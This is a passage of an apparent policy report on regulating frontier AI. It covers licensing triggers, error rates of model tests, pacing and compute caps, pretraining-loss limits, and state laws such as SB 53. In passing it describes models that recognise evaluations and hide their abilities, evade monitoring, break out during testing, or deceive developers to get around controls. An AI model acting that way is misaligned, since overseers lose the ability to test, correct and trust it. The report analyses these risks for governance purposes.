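A trigger based on estimated risk can catch a moderately capable model with poor safeguards, which a capability trigger might miss. But the estimate depends on how many groups would try to misuse the model. If the developer assumes 5 and the true number is 50, the risk is ten times as high as estimated, and no evaluation of the model would detect the mistake. A developer that wants a licence also has a reason to choose the lower number.

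Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk to set the capability thresholds and then decide mainly by capability. With five groups and safeguards that stop 90%, a risk limit of one in 10,000 allows each remaining group a one-in-5,000 chance of success. Experts would have to judge which test results correspond to that much help. This would still be a guess, but they would make it once, in public, before any company had a model waiting for approval.

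### The size of the developer as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate companies instead of models. The rules would apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development passed a large sum, such as $1 billion. They argue mainly that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, including how it secures its research and what it does with models that it never releases. Rules that start with a particular model tend to miss this behavior.

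Spending is easier to audit than capability and harder to reduce than compute. The July FRONTIER Act used it to define a second tier of "large" developers, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months. These developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.

The leading companies would pass such a line almost at once. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI). That is about $1 billion every nine days. Some of the money goes on serving customers, but even if only a tenth counted as development, the company would pass a line of $1 billion over three years in about three months.

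The spending limit would have worked less well earlier. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers in 2023, but it spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure that year and would probably have been below the limit. A company that spends a sixteenth of the limit and quadruples its spending every year reaches the limit in two years, so a small developer today can become a large one before the authority has written its rules.

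Size also doesn't measure danger. A carmaker could spend $1 billion on self-driving software that nobody could use to attack a network, while a dozen people could adapt a powerful downloaded model for very little. Regulators therefore can't use a size trigger to decide whether to license a particular model, though it is a good way to decide whose models to test.

| Trigger | When the authority can apply it | What it catches | What it misses |
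|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Very large training runs | Efficient models, including most Claude models of 2026 if the line is 10^26 |
| Measured capability | During or after training | Any model that passes the test, whoever made it | Abilities that nobody tests for, and danger during early training |
| Estimated risk | After an evaluation and a forecast of misuse | Weak safeguards and careless release, as well as ability | Anything the forecast gets wrong, such as the number of attackers |
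| Size of developer | Before development | Everything a big company does, including models it keeps to itself | Small teams, especially those that adapt downloaded models |

On this evidence, the best arrangement is to select developers by their spending or by one very large training run, then test the capabilities of each model they build. An inexpensive screen of other developers' models would catch some of what this selection misses.

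### What happens when the tests are wrong

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, 2 of them are dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of dangerous models. Over five years the authority tests ten dangerous models. The chance that it catches them all is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the chance that it approves at least one is 65%.

A stricter authority could refuse any model that looks at all suspicious, which would catch more dangerous models but also hold back more safe ones. The table compares the two approaches over five years in which developers submit 10 dangerous models and 90 safe ones.

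| | Lenient authority | Strict authority |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models it catches | 90% | 99% |
| Safe models it wrongly holds back | 10% | 40% |
| Expected number of dangerous models approved | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of approving at least one | 65% | 10% |
| Expected number of safe models held back | 9 | 36 |

Whether the lenient or the strict authority does better depends on the costs. Suppose each dangerous model that gets through has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $50 billion. If holding back a safe model costs $1 billion, the lenient authority's mistakes cost 50 + 9 = $59 billion and the strict authority's cost 5 + 36 = $41 billion. If each delay costs $2 billion, the lenient authority does better, at $68 billion against $77 billion. The two are equal when a delay costs about $1.7 billion. A government would therefore have to estimate the cost of delay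 before it could sensibly decide how strict its tests should be.

Licensing can still be worthwhile despite the 65%, because it lowers the risk compared with having no licence. With the same 5% chance of disaster for each dangerous model on the market, ten such models would bring a 40% chance of at least one disaster. The lenient authority, which approves one in ten of them, cuts that to about 5%.

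These figures assume that the tests fail independently. If there is instead a 10% chance that none of the tests can detect some new kind of danger, the chance of approving at least one of the ten dangerous models falls from 65% to 10%, but when it happens all ten get through. A model that recognises a test and hides its abilities could cause this kind of failure, because the same trick would work every time. Adding more tests of the same kind would not help much.

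Letting developers resubmit a failed model would create another gap. If a developer could submit the same dangerous model three times and the tests erred independently each time, the model's chance of passing would rise from 10% to 27%. The authority should accept a second application only if the developer has changed the model or its safeguards, and should count the earlier failure as evidence.

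A licence triggered by capability would also need some tests that nobody has developed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that don't yet exist. The gap is smaller for cyberattack, because AISI can measure whether a model takes over a hardened network. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took a summer and still couldn't rule out a moderate effect on biological skills. No one has a comparable test for loss of control. A licensing scheme could start with cyberattack, but it would have to rely on cruder evidence and more caution for the other dangers.

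### The MONITOR Act and the practice behind it

The United States already has something like a licensing system, though no law establishes one. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. It also complained that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

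Much of the rest is voluntary. Lau and colleagues report that leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Donald Trump on 29 September, and that OpenAI had by then paused training of its most capable models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

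Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations and could block a dangerous model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Stronger state laws would stay in force. Congress has not passed the bill.

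A statute would make the practice harder to abandon. A company that receives a private request doesn't know what evidence would satisfy the government, and the public doesn't know why one model was cleared and another wasn't. A different official could stop making requests at any time. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier in the month he signed the accord. Under a licensing law, a developer that was refused could normally go to court, and an administration could not drop the scheme unless Congress repealed it. But officials would still decide each case, and they could approve everything or use refusals to punish a company they disliked.

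Because the bill relies on outside verifiers, their independence matters. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called for truly independent monitors inside AI companies. An auditor whom a company picks and pays has a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

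The same precautions would suit AI. The July FRONTIER Act went some way towards them by having a Commerce official license and oversee the verifiers (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). But developers could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier unless the regulator assigned one to them.

Requiring approval only before release also leaves a gap, because a model that breaks out during testing or automates its developer's research can be dangerous before the company applies to sell it. The SAFE AI Act, a rival draft bill, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

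### Models, uses or developers

Many critics of licensing think models are the wrong thing to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model's safety depends on what people do with it. A polite email asking someone to open an attachment is harmless unless the attachment is a virus, and a model that writes the email has no way to check. They think the better defences are downstream, in email filters and security software. On this view, governments should forbid harmful uses and hold users responsible, as they do with computers and telephones.

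Regulating the use of AI works for most everyday harms. A rule on AI in hiring can apply to the employer, and one on chatbots for children can apply to the service, without a licence for the underlying model. It also suits cumulative hazards generally, because they depend on use.

Regulating how AI is used works badly when the law can't deter or reach a user. People who release a pathogen have already accepted the risk of prison, and punishing them afterwards doesn't undo the deaths. With loss of control, there may be no malicious user. Regulators also can't see what people do with models they have downloaded to their own computers. For these dangers, the last convenient point to regulate is before the developer releases the model.

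Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating developers is strongest for dangers that arise inside a company. A licence attached to a product can do little about research that the company automates in private, but a duty on the company can cover it. Rules on uses, models and developers therefore address different problems. A government could sensibly have all three, but it runs into trouble if it has only one and relies on it to solve the problems that the others address.

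### Incumbents, copies abroad and resilience

A licence costs roughly the same whoever applies, so it is a bigger burden for small firms. If an application cost $20 million, that would be 0.05% of the $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure, but a fifth of the budget of a start-up with $100 million. Licensing could leave established companies with a market that nobody else can afford to enter, and when OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, some people suspected that this was its aim.

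A capability threshold limits the damage to start-ups, because one whose model can't do anything dangerous would pay only for the cheap screen. The government could also pay for evaluations out of general taxation. If a start-up has built a model that can take over hospital networks, the firm's size is no reason to license the model. Established companies also don't reliably want strict rules. Hashim writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably have made it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. That is consistent with Anthropic protecting its business, but not with Anthropic expecting licensing to protect it from competition.

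Copying abroad is a more serious problem. Models that anyone can download are already only months behind the best ones, and a licence in one country would not stop a developer in another from publishing its own. Kaplan's disclosure makes this worse. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of full speed around 29,000 of them would take 100 days to do 10^26 operations. An ability that takes a third of that compute would need fewer than 10,000 chips over the same period, and these are easier to hide. This may undermine international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power.

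The licence could still give defenders time to prepare, but only if they use it. Suppose a foreign developer will publish an equally capable model eight months after the American one is ready. With no licence, American hospitals could use the American model to find their own weaknesses for eight months before foreign attackers had an equivalent, though domestic attackers could use it too. If a review held the model back from everyone for three months, the hospitals would have only five. If the authority gave them access during the review, they would keep all eight, and attackers would not have the model for the first three. If the foreign developer trains its model by copying the American model's answers, delaying the public release also delays the foreign model. The licence does not help against a foreign developer that is already ahead, because only an international agreement could restrain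 it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and urge governments to reform their institutions. If they are right, a licence triggered by capability is based on the less important factor. It could also weaken society by keeping useful models from the people who defend its networks.

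The argument for resilience is persuasive for cyberattacks. Defenders can patch software in days, and any improvement protects against every attacker, including those using unlicensed foreign models. Resilience also doesn't depend on identifying which models are dangerous, so the 65% chance of a wrong approval matters less if society can absorb the consequences.

Building resilience to a new pathogen takes much longer, and the pathogen could infect millions of people before anyone had a vaccine. It is hard to say what resilience to loss of control would consist of, apart from people keeping the ability to shut systems down. Refusing a licence, or delaying it for a year while companies that make DNA learn to screen their orders, may be the only measure that works in time.

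## Can limits on the speed of AI development contain a threshold hazard?

A speed limit can postpone the danger from a threshold hazard while people prepare for it, but it can't make the hazard safe. Most speed limits proposed in 2026 are caps meant to slow recursive self-improvement. A cap looks like the wrong tool for that, since dangerous capabilities in separate systems don't add up the way tons of carbon do.

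Each experiment a company runs adds a little to what its researchers know, and that knowledge doesn't fade, so progress toward the threshold accumulates like a pollutant that never decays. If a company is 10 units of progress from the threshold and covers 10 a year, it arrives in one year. At half that speed, it arrives in two. A speed limit therefore delays the company's arrival, and only a limit of zero prevents it.

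Recursive self-improvement also speeds itself up. Suppose AI takes over so much of the research that the last five units go four times as fast as the first five. The first five then take six months and the last five about six weeks. Halving the speed throughout would give people three months for the last five.

Each company needs its own fixed limit. Under a tax, a rich company could pay to go faster, and if companies could trade their allowances, one could buy the others' and reach the threshold sooner.

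### From an open letter to a policy debate

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level appears, in one country or worldwide.

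The letter asked for tools but did not specify what the limit should be. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause, which stops progress and later restarts it, perhaps in worse conditions. Pacing means choosing a speed, and going faster when security and institutions can handle it. He thinks governments will try pacing soon, and will adopt a flawed version unless somebody works out a better one first.

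Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed his position over the same months. In June he wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and automated research, and thought tougher rules might become necessary later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His autumn essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

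In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. The outline combines risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He runs one of the leading AI companies, and a limit that held everyone to the same pace would tend to preserve its lead.

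OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its top models alone in September. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A common limit would spread that burden among the companies, but they would first have to agree on what to measure.

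### Limiting pretraining loss

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the company rewards it for good answers, such as working code. Pretraining loss measures how well the first stage went:

Loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect guessing among. A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7 and a typical probability of 37% for the right token. A loss of 0.76 means a perplexity of 2.1 and a typical probability of 47%.

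By OpenAI's own figures, its loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, as The Rupture Brief reports, and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. OpenAI measures the loss on private code that it keeps out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the curve on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and asked other developers to adopt the measure. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where the company stood.

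He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become harder to audit, because they increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. He therefore proposes a series of "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would go past the first limit until people could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone, such as finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

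The window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

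The proposal is attractive because it replaces a threshold nobody can locate with a visible line. In the experiment with poker chips, groups cooperated when they knew the threshold and failed when they didn't, so even an arbitrary line may help companies hold back together. But the line only works if someone enforces it, and Pachocki did not name an adjudicator.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. The most damaging objection is that loss can't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table combines figures from The Rupture Brief, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index.

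| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A loss limit would therefore have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

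Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a cap on pretraining alone would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

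Comparing companies is also difficult, though this is probably solvable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 90 on a passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and the one that splits it into 120 has a loss of 0.75. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard.

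Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that a third party could build a shared test, and they support a loss limit as a first standard that could be amended. However, they think later training alone may already be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, that system could build smarter ones despite the limit, which would then fail to contain the hazard it was meant for.

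### Limiting the compute that goes into research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit what goes into research instead of what comes out. Both work with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the shares. An independent auditor would check them. The company would then have to move computing power away from capabilities research. Their worked example looks like this, with rounded figures:

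| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough, but simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of a company's computing power reduces it by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing power quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending has, it makes up that factor in about 12 or 13 months. Its capabilities researchers would therefore have roughly the computing power they would otherwise have had a year earlier.

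Capping research at a fixed share of computing power delays it only once. With a fourfold increase in total computing power over a year, 15% of next year's total equals 60% of this year's, so the cap sets research back by about a year. The delay then stops growing unless the regulator keeps lowering the percentage. The delay would be shorter if AI systems found improvements that needed few experiments.

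A cap on research has a clear advantage over a cap on models in that it also slows discoveries about how to build stronger models. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, argues that developers barred from building stronger models will keep discovering how to build them.

### Limiting measured capability

A regulator could also limit capability directly, using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of limit is the most closely tied to the danger, but a developer learns a model's score only after training it. After the 12-point rise of late 2024, o1 would have exceeded a limit of five points every six months, and the regulator could have stopped the company from using the model once it had been trained.

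An average can also hide the ability that matters, since a model with an ordinary overall score might be excellent at AI research. Indexes also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica similarly wants attention on the share of model-building work that AI does, and on whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

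Lifland and colleagues would use an index to gauge how fast capability is rising. Companies would have to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. If capability still rose too fast, the government would raise the minimums. This seems the best use of an imperfect index, because if an error in the score led to a poor adjustment, the government could correct it at the next one.

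They would eventually prefer to limit risk itself, with independent assessors holding each company below, say, a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe per month. That limit would allow each company about an 11% chance over a year, so it would have to be far lower to be reassuring. Enforcing it would also require assessors to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

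### Speed limits in bills

California has the most specific legal proposal for limiting the speed of AI development. State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring it, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Leading developers would report every month how much computing power they use for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state would cap the share of computing power used for recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

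The waiting period slows the feedback directly. If each model helps to build the next and a generation takes four months, a company gets through three generations a year. A three-month wait lengthens the cycle to seven months and cuts the number of generations to about 1.7 a year. Lifland and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

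Becker said the bill would cover the five companies moving fastest, without naming them. That keeps the burden off small firms, but a sixth company could catch up unless the list changes as quickly as the industry does. The quarterly reviews should help with the cap, since a percentage that suits January may be far too loose by October.

The bill has some political support. In November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The same article reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly in January. A package introduced on the same day as Becker's bill includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators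 introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the act in December 2026, those measures would not start until mid-2028. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, so the limits could start after the development they are meant to slow.

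Others in Congress want bans. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a separate ban. A ban sets the speed limit to zero at a chosen threshold, so it is the only kind of limit that would prevent AI from crossing that threshold for as long as it held. The government would not have to choose a percentage, but it would still need a definition of what is banned that inspectors could apply to a half-finished system.

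### What people do with the time

Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up a more durable measure, such as an international agreement. Their proposal would itself help, because in their example it nearly triples the computing power for safety and other research. A loss limit, by contrast, leaves companies free to use the time for anything, including improving reinforcement learning.

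Whatever a limit holds back accumulates, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover call an overhang. Under a loss limit, companies accumulate training methods that they have discovered but not used. Under a cap on research computing, they accumulate chips that a company could switch back overnight, which in the example would multiply its capabilities research more than threefold.

Suppose the threshold is 12 months away and reliable monitoring will take 20 months to develop. A one-year delay moves the threshold to month 24, so the monitoring is ready in time. If companies drop the limit early and use the resources they have stored to make up six months, they reach the threshold at month 18, two months before the monitoring is ready. The limit has still delayed the threshold by six months. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does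 more damage than the extra time prevented, and that lifting the limit gradually would reduce the rush.

Safety researchers learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones, so a month's delay just before the threshold is probably worth more than a month's delay two years earlier. But nobody knows where the threshold is, and a government that waits for the ideal moment to impose limits may act too late.

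Stein-Perlman raises the hardest objection, that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and nobody is likely to find out soon. Pachocki's milestone is meant to answer this, but better monitoring shows only that people could notice some problems. Without an agreed test, a temporary limit either becomes permanent or ends when companies lose patience. The test for lifting a limit is therefore as important as the number chosen for the limit, and none of the proposals has a convincing test yet.

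### Checking that companies comply

A small amount of cheating can put a company well over a tight cap. If the law limits capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power, a company that reports 15% and mislabels another 5% is really using 20%, a third more than allowed. Honest mistakes would also be common. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, including safety work that does so as a side effect, and admit they can't define this precisely.

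Lifland and colleagues would avoid part of the problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety computing, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then need to check only that the work is public. A company would have little reason to hide a breakthrough inside research that its rivals will read.

Auditors would need access to logs, training data and methods, because outsiders can't tell from a published score whether it was manipulated. They would also need to be independent of the companies, as Gujarat's pollution audits showed. OpenAI's two essays mentioned no outside verifier, as The Rupture Brief pointed out, while Kaplan's reply supported evaluators inside companies. Verified disclosure would be useful even before any legal limit, because a company that holds back could prove it to the others.

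### Research abroad and rivalry with China

With a threshold hazard, a single company that moves abroad and continues development there could undo all of a limit's benefit, whereas factories that move abroad to escape a carbon cap undo only some of it. State laws are especially vulnerable to this, although California has unusual leverage because so much of the industry is there. A law could count a company's computing power wherever its chips are, but that would cover existing companies better than new ones founded elsewhere to avoid the rule.

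Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. How much an American slowdown would help China depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American progress. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and a limit halves their speed. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead disappears after 16 months. Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If that slowed them by a quarter, the lead would last 32 months.

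This reply is persuasive for a limit on research but weaker for a limit on models. Under a loss limit, American companies would keep discovering methods they could not use, and anyone who stole those methods could use them immediately. Stein-Perlman expects such a theft would probably end the pacing. The limit therefore has to come with security, and even a well-enforced American limit is only a way to gain a year or two for negotiation. Amodei's first essay called for such talks, and the White House has since agreed on an incident hotline with China.

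### The cost of delay

Slower progress delays benefits as well as dangers. Amodei, a biologist by training, went into AI because he thought it would be the fastest route to new medicines. If more advanced AI would save two million lives a year, delaying it by a year would mean about two million more deaths. If the feared disaster would kill a billion people, the delay would be justified only if it lowered the chance of disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points.

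That is a low bar for anyone who puts the danger at several per cent and thinks people would use the year well. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 should oppose the delay, because the loss from waiting would outweigh the benefit of removing the danger entirely. The type of limit also affects how much people lose by waiting. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get 51% of the computing power instead of 19%, so hospitals and laboratories could use existing models far more while they waited for better ones.

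## Which kind of hazard do current laws and bills address?

American laws on frontier AI cover almost only threshold hazards, because lawmakers have defined the harm as a single large disaster. European law also covers harm that builds up, but its firmest duties concern threshold hazards too. Two hypothetical cases, each costing $1.2 billion, help show the limits of what each law and bill covers.

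In the first case, a companion chatbot slightly worsens the mood of its ten million users. If each user would pay $10 a month to avoid the effect, the harm totals $1.2 billion a year. A slight average effect can also seriously harm a small share of users. Suppose the chatbot lowers mood by 0.05 standard deviations, mood follows a bell curve, and the 5% of people with the lowest mood are clinically depressed. This would add about 54,000 cases of depression, and no doctor could tell which ones the chatbot had caused. These figures are hypothetical, since studies of real chatbots have found small and mixed effects.

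In the second case, a criminal gang uses a new AI model to break into a payments company and destroys $1.2 billion of the company's property in one night. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train and its developer earns more than $500 million a year, so both are big enough for the American laws to apply.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do one of these things:

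- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law would not cover the chatbot. The chatbot does none of the listed things, and low mood is not property damage. Even if a court counted depression as a serious injury, the 54,000 cases would far exceed the law's threshold of 50 people but would not count as a single incident, because they are spread over a year.

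The gang's attack is large and sudden enough to meet the definition but might still fall outside it. The clause on weapons covers help that a model gives to people, but the clause on cyberattacks covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight. The attack would probably count if the gang named a target and left the model alone for 15 hours, but probably not if a gang member approved each step, even though the damage would be the same. The definition also excludes falls in a company's share price, and a court would have to decide whether it covers lost sales.

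Lawmakers made the law this narrow on purpose. Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In response to opponents of SB 53, the legislature then dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

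There is a reasonable case for the single-incident rule. If the law instead counted total losses over a year, a $1 billion threshold would cover many popular products, since ten million customers each losing a little over $8 a month would reach it. It is also easier to establish what happened, and which model was involved, in a single disaster. But the rule excludes cumulative hazards from the law completely, and no equivalent California law covers them.

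### Three states with one definition

New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, almost word for word, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the state rewrote in 2026. Illinois does too, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). CSIS lists a Michigan bill among those that take a similar approach. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 led several states to repeal or narrow their AI laws, but the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that it did not stop California, New York or Illinois. The shared definition comes close to being a national one, because these three states have about a fifth of the country's population and, by lawmakers' estimates reported by Capitol News Illinois, about 40% of the American AI market.

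The laws use different mechanisms. The dates for New York and Illinois come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
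| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | A statement every two years and a share of the office's costs | A statement and a fee |

In all three states, a large developer writes its own safety framework, including the capability thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous. It must publish the framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but it can't block the model. A developer that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to promise little and to word its promises vaguely.

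*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason to let developers write the first draft of the rules, but a weaker reason to keep fines small. A $1 million fine would equal about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure in the summer of 2026.

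New York comes closest to requiring a licence. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and people to contact, and the state doesn't test the model before accepting it.

The main new feature of Illinois's law is the independent audit that California dropped (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Illinois has adopted neither of the precautions that worked in Gujarat. The audit also checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a dangerous model and a weak framework could pass.

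All three laws leave many near misses out of their reporting requirements. A developer must report stolen model files or a loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers a bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around the developer's controls must be reported only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. If nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer, these laws would not have required developers to report the break-ins by models under test in summer 2026. Such incidents are among the few warnings a government can expect before a disaster from a threshold hazard.

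### Europe's wider definition

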